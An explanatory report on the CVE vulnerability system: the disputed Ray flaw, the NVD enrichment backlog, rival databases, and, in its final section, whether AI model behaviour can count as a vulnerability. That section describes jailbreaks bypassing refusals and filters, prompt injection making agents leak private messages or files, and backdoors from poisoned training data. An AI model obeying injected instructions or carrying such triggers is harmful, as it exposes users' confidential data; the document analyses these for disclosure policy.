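The best-known disputed record in AI software concerns Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI and other Python programs over many machines. Anyscale, the company behind it, has named Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. People send work to a group of machines running Ray through a job submission interface, which in 2023 did not check who they were. Anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run any code. Berenice Flores Garcia of the security firm Bishop Fox warned that an attacker could get into the operating system of every machine in the group, or try to steal the group's credentials for Amazon's cloud.

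According to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, Anyscale disclosed five reported flaws in November 2023 and fixed four of them. It did not accept that the fifth, Ray's lack of authentication, was a vulnerability or even a bug, and called it "a long-standing design decision". Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run code that people send to it, so users had to keep it away from exposed networks and untrusted systems. The company had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it too much and leave their machines badly protected. It planned to add some form of authentication in a later version but gave no date.

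MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, published on 28 November 2023, is tagged as disputed. It includes Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because the documentation restricts Ray to a "strictly controlled network environment". It also includes CISA's severity score of 9.8.

In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been using the flaw for seven months and had compromised thousands of Ray servers. The attackers were stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency and could also reach sensitive data. Oligo's evidence that the attacks happened is stronger than its evidence of their scale. It told TechTarget that it had observed about 500 exposed internet addresses, which could mean hundreds of organisations, and that one address can represent many users. Anyscale replied that none of its customers had reported related malicious activity, but many Ray users are not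 Anyscale customers because the software is free to download.

Within about a day, Anyscale released a tool that lets users check whether they have accidentally exposed their machines. From version 2.52.0, users can also choose to require a token, a kind of password, from anyone who submits a job. MITRE added this option to the record, which was still disputed at its last update in December 2025.

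### What did the tag cost?

Oligo warned that many development teams might not know about the risk because Anyscale had not addressed it. Automated scanners could easily miss it too, and the disputed tag was only one reason. The part of the record that MITRE wrote gives the vendor, product and version as "n/a", so a scanner that relied on it had nothing to match. CISA filled in these fields in 2024, but listed only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A scanner that matched exact versions would still have missed later releases, even though users could not turn on token authentication until version 2.52.0.

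Scanner makers can also choose to hide disputed records. The rules require CVE Program members to show the tag and the explanation, and NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) puts the word "Disputed" directly under the title. Companies that only use the data don't have to show the tag or the explanation.

The tag can hardly have caused all of the damage. Oligo found that one of the addresses involved had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023, almost three months before the record existed. The first mining software it noticed dates from 21 February 2024. Machines stayed open mainly because their owners had exposed them and Ray had no authentication to stop intruders. Anyscale would probably have kept its design even without the tag. The tag may have given busy security teams a reason to put the problem aside, but no one has measured how many did.

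Having no record at all would have been worse for users. If Anyscale had been a CNA with the right to decide first whether to number the flaw, it would have got a number only if somebody had complained and a Root had overruled the company.

Anyscale's argument has some merit. A service that runs other people's code is not broken when it does so, and a private network can be a reasonable way to protect it. But the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) recommended without exception that CNAs treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. The August 2026 rules strengthen Anyscale's case by exempting well-documented and widely known defaults, though they still favour counting those that allow direct exploitation. They also advise against counting well-documented changes that users make to the default settings as vulnerabilities.

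The outcome depends on which setting is considered the problem. Anyscale has a good case if the problem is that users put Ray on an open network, since they chose to do that. Its case is weaker if the problem is that Ray accepted jobs from strangers, because that was the default and anyone who could reach the interface could exploit it directly. The second view seems stronger. Hundreds of exposed addresses suggest that the warning in the documentation was not widely known, or at least not widely followed. Even if Anyscale was right that it had nothing to repair, its users needed to act, which is one of the situations in which the rules recommend a CVE ID.

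### Should every dispute have an end?

Records like Ray's can stay disputed for years. On 1 October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed whether to allow this. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others preferred the existing policy, under which the record presents both sides and users decide based on how they use the product. The Board did not settle the question, but asked its strategic planning group to compile a list of all open disputes for review.

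The case for showing both views dates back to at least December 2017, when a contributor to a CVE Program mailing list proposed marking a disputed entry with the objector's name and a short reason, such as "crash only". Everyone else could "keep right on moving" or treat disputed entries differently if they wished. We Speak CVE's *CVE Record Disputes Explained*, a 2026 podcast episode with guests from Cisco, Qualys, Red Hat and MITRE, also covers why it can be healthy for users to see some disputes.

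This works well for users who have time to read the explanation and know how the product is set up. A hospital or a small company that relies on a scanner may see only a score, or nothing. A final decision would help these users most because they could act on it without studying the argument.

A panel could handle the number of cases. runZero's audit found 351 records from 2023 to 2025 that were still disputed, and two or three new ones appear each week. Some would be hard to decide even with unlimited time. The 2022 policy already recognised cases in which neither side could prove its point. Others, including those of Ray and the "ip" package, are less about facts than about whether the maker or the user should prevent the harm. A panel that ruled on these would set policy for the whole industry and would need standards that the CVE Program has only begun to write. At the January 2026 meeting,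 participants agreed that better software for tracking disputes would not be enough without clearer policies, applied more consistently.

The existing policy is also less even-handed than it sounds. If a vendor objects to a published record, both views can stay on display indefinitely, but if a researcher objects to a vendor's refusal and loses on appeal, no record shows the researcher's view. This happened with curl's leading-dot bug. MITRE could in principle publish such cases with a disputed tag from the start, but that would bring back the alerts Stenberg complains about, for flaws that almost nobody will ever encounter.

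## Why did authority over software vulnerabilities split up?

For most of its history, the CVE Program had one public list of names, and most users went to one database, the NVD, for severity scores and product data. Since 2024, both have proved less dependable than users assumed. NIST could not keep the NVD complete, and in April 2025 the CVE Program came within a day of losing its funding. European organisations built their own systems, while China already had a separate one that served different purposes.

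### How the NVD fell behind

The NVD copies each new CVE record within about an hour of publication. Contract analysts then enrich it, mainly by adding the severity score and product data. In February 2024 their contract lapsed and enrichment almost stopped, according to an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the U.S. Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department (*Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026).

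NIST awarded a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June. The inspector general calculated that NIST needed to process about 6,200 a month to meet that deadline, but it never processed more than 5,000. Even with every analyst fully trained and working on nothing else, it could have processed only about 5,300. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

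The analysts had generally kept up until the contract lapsed and the backlog began, but rising volume made recovery much harder. In 2025 NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year but about 6,000 fewer than the CVE Program published. The inspector general blamed much of the backlog on management, because NIST had no strategic plan for the NVD and gave its analysts unrelated tasks. That criticism seems fair for 2024. But NIST fell short even in its most productive year, and submissions in early 2026 were nearly a third higher again, so better management alone would probably not have closed the gap for long.

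Some urgent flaws also had to wait for analysis. The inspector general checked 226 vulnerabilities that CISA had added to its catalogue of exploited flaws before NIST had analysed them. NIST took longer than one weekday for 34% of them. The inspector general chose the one-day standard because NIST had set none, but federal agencies then had only two weeks to fix such flaws.

In May 2024 CISA began to enrich records itself, doing nearly all the same tasks as NIST. NIST could have used the results to reduce its backlog, but the NVD's software could not show who had supplied a piece of data. NIST did not want CISA's work to look like that of its own analysts, so it waited until March 2025 to use it. The inspector general considered this delay needless, since both agencies are federal and work from the same public information, and estimated that the overlap between the two programmes wasted about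 $200,000. NIST had a point, though, because readers need to know who gave a score to judge how far to trust it.

### What NIST stopped doing

On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up trying to enrich every record. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that this was "just something we can't keep up with", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST now gives priority to three groups, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* sets out in full:

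- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws
- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as operating systems, web browsers, identity systems and backup tools

Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST does not plan to enrich them soon. It also moved the backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and NIST will do so as resources allow.

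The list of critical software has no category for AI models or agents. A flaw in an AI product gets priority only if federal agencies use the product, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or the product falls into a listed category. A flaw in an AI tool that only private companies use could therefore wait indefinitely.

NIST could hardly have kept its old aim in 2026. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, forecast about 50,000 new CVE records for the year, and by September the count was already well above that. Mascellino cites a later projection of 96,000. At its 2025 pace, NIST would enrich fewer than half of those.

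Under the April rules, NIST also stopped routinely giving its own severity scores to flaws that CNAs had already scored, so the CNAs now largely decide severity. The inspector general found that NIST had informally begun doing this in June 2025, ten months before the announcement. By August 2025, nearly 80% of CNAs included scores in their submissions, and CISA scored the submissions that lacked them. NIST can still rescore a flaw if somebody notices a problem with the CNA's score and NIST agrees that it does not fit.

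The inspector general thought NIST could do without most of its own scores, and estimated that scoring less would free about $800,000 over two years. When the audit's evaluators scored vulnerabilities independently, their results were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score, so the 12% figure may not reflect how consistent they are. The inspector general also pointed out that a vendor may know things about its product that NIST's analysts cannot find in public sources. These are decent reasons to think a vendor's score can be as accurate as NIST's, but a vendor that scores its own product is still not an independent judge of it.

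### What a scanner does with an empty record

Missing product data can cause more trouble than a missing score. A scanner can match a machine's software to a CVE record only if both use the same product names. People might call one product "Acme Mail", "AcmeMail" or "Acme Mail Server", so the NVD's analysts give it a standard name under the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) scheme. They also specify which versions have the flaw, for example from 4.0 up to but not including 4.2. If a machine runs version 4.1, the scanner raises an alert.

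If the record contains no such data, as with MITRE's record for Ray, the scanner reports a vulnerable machine the same way it reports a safe one, and the security team has no reason to investigate. CNAs have to supply a product name, but a scanner cannot always match a name written for human readers.

Tom Alrich considers the lack of machine-readable identifiers the CVE Program's most important problem. Alrich told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records have none, but gave no figure. Alrich also has an interest in the subject, as the leader of a group developing another kind of software identifier. The inspector general's audit does support the view that the work is hard to keep up with, since it describes product matching as manual and slow. Product matching and scoring together took about 80% of the time that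 analysts spent on enrichment.

Around 300,000 users used the NVD in the 30 days before 7 April 2026. When NIST adds no product data to a record, they can work out which products are affected themselves, rely on CISA's data or pay for a commercial database. A bank can do this more easily than a small charity. Two data suppliers may also disagree about whether a product is affected. NIST used to settle that question for everyone who relied on its data.

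### The scare of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE Board that its federal contract to run the CVE Program would expire the next day. According to CPO Magazine, if the contract had lapsed, existing records would have stayed available on GitHub, but no new ones would have been added. Hundreds of CNAs could judge vulnerabilities and assign identifiers, but they all published through infrastructure that MITRE ran and the US government paid for.

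CISA extended the program's funding at the last minute, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that the extension lasted 11 months, until March 2026. The program kept publishing after that date, and in September 2026 a senior CISA official said the agency would sustain it "into the foreseeable future". That is a statement of intent, and the program still has the same main funder.

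Several members of the CVE Board responded to the scare by announcing the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that could take over the program. CISA rejected such ideas and said that leadership belonged to the agency. The foundation has meanwhile proposed changes that would make sense under either owner. Its *Improving CVE* suggests a shared ticketing system for disputed records and for duplicate identifiers found after publication. Anyone with a stake in a case could look up its status.

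### Europe builds alongside

In May 2025, a few weeks after the scare, ENISA opened the European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD). The EU had already ordered the database in a 2022 cybersecurity directive, though the timing made it look like a response to the scare. Each entry has its own EUVD number and normally lists the CVE ID as well, so users can move between the European and American records of the same flaw.

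The Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE) departs more radically from the CVE Program by issuing identifiers without it. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, launched GCVE in April 2025. Each participating organisation becomes a GCVE Numbering Authority, or GNA, and receives a number that goes into every identifier it issues. CIRCL is number 1, so its identifiers begin with GCVE-1. A GNA doesn't need a Root's approval and sets its own policy on what to number. GCVE reserves the number 0 for existing CVE records, so CVE-2025-55182 can also be written as GCVE-0-2025-55182.

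GNAs could have gone on issuing identifiers if MITRE's contract had lapsed. A researcher turned away by both a vendor and its Root might also find a GNA willing to number the flaw. But two GNAs can number the same flaw, and no higher body can make either withdraw its identifier. Somebody has to notice the overlap and link the entries. RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup*, a public search site, helps by combining records from CVE, GNAs and other sources. It also carries six catalogues of exploited flaws, including those of CISA, ENISA and CIRCL, though only CISA's sets deadlines for US agencies.

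ENISA is seeking influence inside the CVE Program while building European services alongside it. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who heads its vulnerability services, told Help Net Security that a global service should not depend too heavily on a potential "single point of failure". He preferred to keep the shared CVE system and divide the work among more organisations. In April 2026 ENISA, already a Root, was becoming a top-level Root. That would put it on the same level as MITRE and CISA, so a European agency could make the final decision on disputes in its branch. All branches would still use the same identifiers, but the decision in a borderline case might come to depend on the vendor's branch.

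### China's separate channel

China has run two national databases for well over a decade. The China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) belongs to an evaluation centre with links to the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. The national computer emergency response team runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD). Each database has its own numbering, and many entries in both also include a CVE ID.

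A Chinese rule that took effect on 1 September 2021 matters more than the numbering. Under it, a company that supplies network products in China must report any vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rule also restricts publication before a fix is ready and forbids anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. On its face, it allows a researcher in China who finds a flaw in an American product to tell the vendor, but not to take the unpublished details to MITRE if the vendor refuses to assign an identifier.

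Alibaba Cloud soon came under pressure to give the ministry priority. In late 2021 one of its engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in software worldwide, and reported it to the tool's maintainers. That December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it had not also told the ministry promptly.

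The American, European and Chinese databases may all end up with matching entries for a flaw like this, but shared identifiers don't affect who learns of it first. Under the 2021 rule, the Chinese state can learn of a flaw before a fix exists and before the public has any name for it, and could use that time to protect its own networks or attack other people's.

### When does a split do harm?

Most of these systems can exist side by side without confusing anyone, as long as their entries point to the same CVE ID.

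| System | Who runs it | Identifier | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | NIST | CVE ID | Adds scores and product data, with priority for three groups |
| CISA's enrichment programme | CISA | CVE ID | Adds scores and an assessment of how urgent the flaw is |
| EUVD | ENISA | Its own, normally with the CVE ID | Gives Europe a public database |
| GCVE | CIRCL and the GNAs | Its own, with a form for CVE IDs | Lets organisations number flaws without a Root |
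| CNNVD and CNVD | Chinese state bodies | Their own, often with the CVE ID | Collect and publish flaws for China |

Overlap can be useful. Tod Beardsley (writing as todb, 2026) defends it as redundancy in *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*. The events of 2024 support his argument, since CISA was able to provide data when the NVD had almost stopped. A shared CVE ID also makes disagreement visible. EchoLeak's two severity scores appear under one ID, so a careful reader can see that two sources judged the same flaw differently. The harm comes when a company knows about only one of the scores.

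Giving one flaw two identifiers hides the fact that both refer to the same problem, as happened with a flaw in React. On 3 December 2025, React's developers disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182. It let an attacker run code on a server by sending it a specially made web request, without logging in. Next.js contains a copy of the affected React code, and its users received a warning about the same flaw under a second identifier, CVE-2025-66478.

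The second identifier, for Next.js, made the danger visible to people who did not know they were running React's server code. Next.js carries that code inside its own package, so a scanner that searched a website's list of components for the vulnerable React packages could miss it. But both identifiers described the same mistake in the same code, so the second record did not last.

Suppose three companies run the same vulnerable Next.js website. The first company's scanner includes the React identifier but checks only for separately installed React packages, so it raises no alert. The second company's scanner raises an alert under the Next.js identifier, then drops it when that record is rejected, although the website is still vulnerable. The third company's scanner has data that lists Next.js as affected under the React identifier, and its alert stays until somebody installs the fix. CISA's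 catalogue of exploited flaws used only the React identifier, so an agency that searched for the Next.js identifier would not have found the deadline for fixing the flaw.

A single identifier was correct here, but it protected Next.js users only if somebody had also listed Next.js among the affected products, which is part of enrichment. When public product data are late or incomplete, a vendor has an understandable reason to want a separate identifier so that scanners detect its product. The NVD's decline therefore gives vendors more reason to seek duplicates, and each duplicate is another record that somebody has to sort out.

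### Attempts to repair the centre

CISA published a plan for better CVE records in September 2026. It defines quality by the program's governance, participation by the software community, data infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures include the share of records that meet set criteria, how often CNAs have to correct records after publication, and how well the program identifies and resolves conflicts of interest. Such conflicts could matter because vendors judge their own products.

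Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, told Starks that CISA could already calculate many of these measures but does not publish them. She saw the plan as a basis for a future framework. Brian Fox of the software security company Sonatype welcomed the plan's breadth but wanted to see better data before believing in a new era. Alrich objected that the plan would not fix the missing software identifiers. This is the most serious of the three criticisms, because a program could do well on governance and uptime while scanners still failed to match its records to software.

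CISA has also been taking over more of the system. On 17 September it opened a new version of VINCE, a platform where researchers and vendors discuss flaws before publication. Carnegie Mellon University had hosted the original since 2020 with CISA's sponsorship, but CISA hosts and manages the replacement itself, according to French (2026) in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. This may well make reporting easier, but it ties another part of the process to a single agency's budget. The 2025 scare exposed that weakness, and CISA has had budget cuts since.

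NIST took a more open-ended approach and asked the public how to modernise the NVD. It published a request for information with 30 questions on 12 August 2026 and set a deadline of 13 October for answers. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reports that NIST wants vulnerability management to become "continuous, contextual, and automated" and considers periodic scans and manual fixes increasingly inadequate. NIST has also started to revise CPE, its scheme for naming products (NIST, *Shaping the NVD for the Future*).

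NIST turned to AI before it had the answers. It is developing V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records, and hopes the tool will eventually provide a basis for evaluating vulnerability information. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) advertised a September presentation on an AI agent workflow for enrichment, with early results from its use at the NVD. If it works, NIST could resume giving second opinions on severity and supply product data for records that no analyst has time to read. Product data are probably easier to start with, because there is a definite answer to whether version 4.1 contains a flaw. Severity is harder to automate well, because developers need correct scores to test a tool against, and the inspector general's evaluators rarely agreed on them.

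The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and the Software Safety Institute responded jointly to NIST's request. Their response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes and treated the NVD's troubles as part of a larger need to rebuild the CVE system. A year earlier, *CVE at a Crossroads* (2025), by Leiserson and Lord, both former US officials, had called for a global catalogue of vulnerabilities with more inclusive and transparent governance than the CVE Program has. Other countries would help fund and operate it.

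Under this plan, national databases could still differ as long as they built on the shared catalogue, as the EUVD already does, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This fits the evidence from the React case better than a single database for everyone or unconnected numbering schemes. It would also have reduced the risk in April 2025, when one expiring contract threatened the whole list. But more funders would mean more governments with a say in the rules, and the plan depends on the US government to lead the negotiations.

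In July 2026 the White House added another body, Gold Eagle, an AI-backed clearinghouse that collects reports of software vulnerabilities from government and industry, decides which are most urgent and coordinates fixes. Muncaster (2026), in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, describes its purpose as speeding up the discovery, ranking and repair of flaws that AI finds. Participants include CISA, the departments of the Treasury and Defense, open-source organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was expected to join. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

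Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations choose what to fix first. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that its software, which CISA and the Treasury launched in August, also identifies duplicate reports and helps validate them. CNAs also have to decide whether a flaw exists and whether it already has a name. Gold Eagle could prevent duplicates like the one for Next.js by passing its findings to CNAs early. But if it keeps its own list of which flaws are real and new, its participants and the public could end up relying on different verdicts. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would work with CISA's existing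 programmes.

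## Can an AI model's behaviour count as a vulnerability?

When ordinary software has a flaw, somebody can usually find the lines of code that cause it. The cause is harder to locate in an AI model, which consists mainly of weights, often billions of numbers that an automatic training process sets. No programmer chose the weights that make a chatbot reveal a secret. Two layers of ordinary software surround the weights. A framework loads and runs them, and an application, the product people use, determines what the model can read and do. Much of the disagreement over AI vulnerabilities is about which layer should get the CVE ID.

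Under rule 4.2.3 of the CVE rules, a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rule lists AI and machine learning among its examples. A vendor therefore cannot turn down a request just because the product is a model. Notes from a workshop that the CVE Program (2024) held for CNAs make the same point: "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" In spring 2024, participants in another workshop tested a draft of the rules on examples of AI "vulnerabilities". According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), they saw no reason not to assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models. They still had to work out which behaviours are vulnerabilities.

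### Applying the rules to a model

A behaviour needs a security impact to count as a vulnerability, so a chatbot that gets a date wrong does not have one. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and often add a filter for forbidden content, and a jailbreak gets past both. Rule 4.1.6 recommends against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. A virus scanner that misses a new virus is imperfect in this sense, and a model that refuses 99 dangerous requests but answers the hundredth seems similar.

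The rule allows exceptions if the technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or if its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. For example, a filter might read only the first thousand words of a message and miss a forbidden request placed after them. This flaw is an ordinary programming mistake and could get a number. The "fundamentally ineffective" exception is vaguer because the rule sets no threshold for it. A critic could argue that a filter meets this description if any patient attacker can defeat it.

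Some guardrail bypasses do get CVE numbers. PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes a chatbot whose restrictions an attacker could override with logical tricks, possibly exposing "sensitive or restricted data". If the data were confidential, the number is easy to defend, but if Millie only discussed topics its owner had prohibited, rule 4.1.6 weighs against assigning one.

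Rule 4.2.14 affects how many CVE IDs a problem gets. Suppose 500 companies build email assistants on the same model, and text hidden in an email can make any of them forward private messages. If there is a secure way to use the model, each assistant known to be vulnerable must get its own ID; otherwise, a single ID must cover them all. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate IDs. One secure design would stop the assistant from sending anything while it handles strangers' emails. Customers might find such an assistant less useful, but because the design exists, under this rule the IDs mostly go to applications.

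Flaws in the weights are harder to number, because each must be "independently fixable" to get its own number, and it is hard to say which ones are. A programmer can often correct one function without changing the rest of the program, but training a model to resist a jailbreak changes many weights at once. Training against requests disguised as fiction might also stop requests in a rare language, have no effect on them, or bring back a jailbreak that had stopped working, and the developer can only find out by testing.

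Under rule 4.2.12, a CNA that is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable should assign a single ID. Applying this rule literally to jailbreaks could produce one record per model, stating that people can jailbreak it. The record would stay open as long as any jailbreak worked, and a security team alerted to it would have nothing to do. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) had already discussed how the "unpatchability" of AI vulnerabilities affects coordinated disclosure, in which the parties normally keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready.

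### NVIDIA's case for leaving models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument against assigning CVE IDs to models. The company sorts most proposed model CVEs into three groups: flaws in the software around the model, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviours such as bias or memorised data. It accepts CVE IDs for the first group. It would generally use supply-chain checks to address tampering, and application design to address statistical behaviours.

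NVIDIA proposes two tests for a model-level CVE. One is whether the model has failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property. The other is whether the issue is unique to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it, rather than an instance of an attack that works on all models. NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in almost every case.

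NVIDIA's main analogy is SQL injection. A poorly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database query, so the visitor can extract private data. The CVE ID goes to the website because the database worked as designed. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack also works as designed, and that the application has failed to control access or detect malicious queries.

The analogy fits some attacks well. If someone copies a model by sending it millions of queries, the service could have limited the number of queries. The analogy fits prompt injection less well. Databases have a dependable way to keep commands separate from data, so a website that mixes them has made an avoidable mistake. In AI systems, as Cisco points out, commands and data generally do not have distinct channels. A developer can limit the damage an injected instruction does, but cannot count on the model to treat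 it as data.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for poisoned training data. An attacker who slips malicious examples into the data can give a model a hidden trigger, for instance so that it mislabels any image containing a certain mark. The poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and avoid, and NVIDIA thinks a CVE ID may be justified, though it often prefers supply-chain checks even here. The CVE rules support this exception. Under rules 4.1.7 and 4.1.8, a product that somebody has modified to be malicious may count as a vulnerability, so a popular model with a backdoor could get a CVE ID. General-purpose malicious code must not count, which would exclude a model built for crime.

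Other parts of NVIDIA's case fit the rules less well. Its summary of the CVE definition covers weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, but omits the second half, on conditions or "behaviors" that allow the violation of a security policy. It also describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas the rules recommend an ID whether or not a fix exists. MITRE's list of weakness types also has a branch for weaknesses specific to AI. Its entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, places the weakness in how a product constructs its prompts, which supports NVIDIA's case. But CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that mishandle deliberately altered inputs. NVIDIA's example of a model working as trained is an attack of this kind, in which a model reads a stop sign as a speed limit. Not every instance of a listed weakness is a vulnerability, but MITRE evidently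 thinks that the recognition system can be at fault.

NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome, since it publishes AI models, which would rarely get CVE IDs under its proposal. It also makes frameworks, which would still get them. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem*, notes that flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server have received standard CVE entries and patches. The proposal would also shift work to application makers, who may be less ready for it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to do so, while many application providers had generic policies that did not address AI security.

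### Four behaviours under two standards

Instead of stretching "vulnerability", one can use a wider category, such as *FLARE-AI*'s "flaw", which includes violations of policies unrelated to security. The two approaches classify four common kinds of behaviour differently.

| Behaviour | Vulnerability under the CVE rules? | CVE ID under NVIDIA's approach? | Flaw in the wider sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
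| A lending model marks down applicants because of their names | No, since there is no security impact | No | Yes, if a policy bars discrimination |
| A model recites a private phone number from its training data | Arguably, as a loss of confidentiality | Not for the model | Yes |
| A jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison | Usually not | Not for the model | Yes, if the developer forbids such answers |
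| Hidden text makes an agent hand a confidential file to an outsider | Usually, in the application | Yes, for the application | Yes |

Bias is the clearest argument for a wider category. The lending model could do serious harm with no attacker and no breach, and no sensible reading of the CVE rules would cover it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that content safety problems dominate recorded AI incidents, while disclosure policies and academic research concentrate more on technical issues. A system that recognised only vulnerabilities would therefore miss much of what goes wrong. But a wider category would have a looser standard, because people can read an implicit policy into almost any product. A body that accepted every flaw in the wider sense would have to judge fairness and medical advice as well as security.

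NVIDIA's argument is weakest for memorised data. NVIDIA says the model is behaving as expected, and that measures such as differential privacy or query monitoring belong at the level of the system. But differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result, usually has to be applied during training, and a company that builds an application on a finished model did not train it. Query monitoring doesn't help if anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves. NVIDIA's uniqueness test also gives an unclear result. All large models memorise something, but if one recites a particular person's phone number and another does not, users have a practical reason to know which one does. Giving the model a CVE ID seems reasonable in such a case, at least if someone can extract the data reliably.

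It is often difficult to identify a policy that a jailbroken model has violated. At the October 2024 workshop, members of the CVE Program's AI Working Group remarked that language model providers are generally not specific about what their models will not generate. Even when a provider has a specific rule, such as one against explaining poisons, the rule concerns content, and breaking it need not give an attacker access to anything. "Flaw" is a better term for such a failure than "vulnerability", and using it avoids assigning a permanent number.

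Under both standards, a flaw that lets an attacker mislead an agent counts as a vulnerability. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, had a flaw that let an attacker extract a private discussion by prompt injection (CVE-2024-3303). The CIRCL entry lists GitLab as the affected product, gives the fixed versions and files the flaw under CWE-1427. That is how NVIDIA would want it handled, and a scanner can use the entry. This case and EchoLeak show that Keller's claim that prompt injection cases typically get no CVE ID because they concern "system behavior" is too sweeping. But GitLab agreed that it had something to fix. When ServiceNow's agents leaked a confidential ticket, the company considered the behaviour intended, so agreement that CVE IDs belong to applications did not help its customers.

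### Two years of drafting

The CVE Program set out to write guidance on such cases in 2024. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for August, its AI Working Group considered ordinary flaws in AI tools straightforward. The group was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, or whether a model trained on medical conditions had a vulnerability if somebody used it for business decisions. It was also unsure how to record the version of a service that changes every day.

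By October the group had some early positions. Poor responses would not get CVE IDs, but a model that violated an explicit or implicit security policy might. The group also discussed models that write insecure code. Since the same model can write secure code too, members thought judging such a model might require statistical methods.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for December record that a Board member called it urgent to decide what counts as an AI vulnerability, because outside organisations might otherwise do so. The working group surveyed its members on which cases they would number, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January call the results "surprisingly mixed". This is fairly good evidence that the general rules do not produce consistent decisions about AI, since the respondents had been studying the question for months.

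Keller reports the group's early conclusion that prompt injections can receive CVE IDs if they cause a familiar security problem, such as exposing personal data, but generally should not if they merely get past a detector. This applies rule 4.1.6 to AI and would let a CNA decide many cases by what the attacker gained.

In May 2025 a draft of the guidance was circulating, and the group was planning tags to mark AI-related records. By 1 October 2025 it had a draft playbook to show the CVE Board, covering prompt injection and model files that run hidden code when loaded. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not in models. NVIDIA agrees, but its support is not fully independent, because Erick Galinkin, who spoke for NVIDIA at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), had presented the working group's progress with Board member Scott Lawler in October 2024.

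There is no sign that the playbook reached a final version. In October 2025 the Board had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The notes of the July 2026 forum do not mention it, and the August 2026 rules do not list it among the documents that CNAs may need to consult. By then the program had turned much of its attention to AI that finds flaws in other software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies would act as CNAs for vulnerabilities that their models discover.

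Outside bodies have meanwhile begun to do what the Board member feared. SecurityBrief reports that the CSAI Foundation is organising work on coordinating vulnerabilities specific to AI agents. Vendors also set their own limits. OpenAI (2025), for example, excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy. This probably complies with rule 4.2.3, because the exclusion depends on the kind of behaviour, not on whether the product is AI.

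### How many AI vulnerabilities have numbers?

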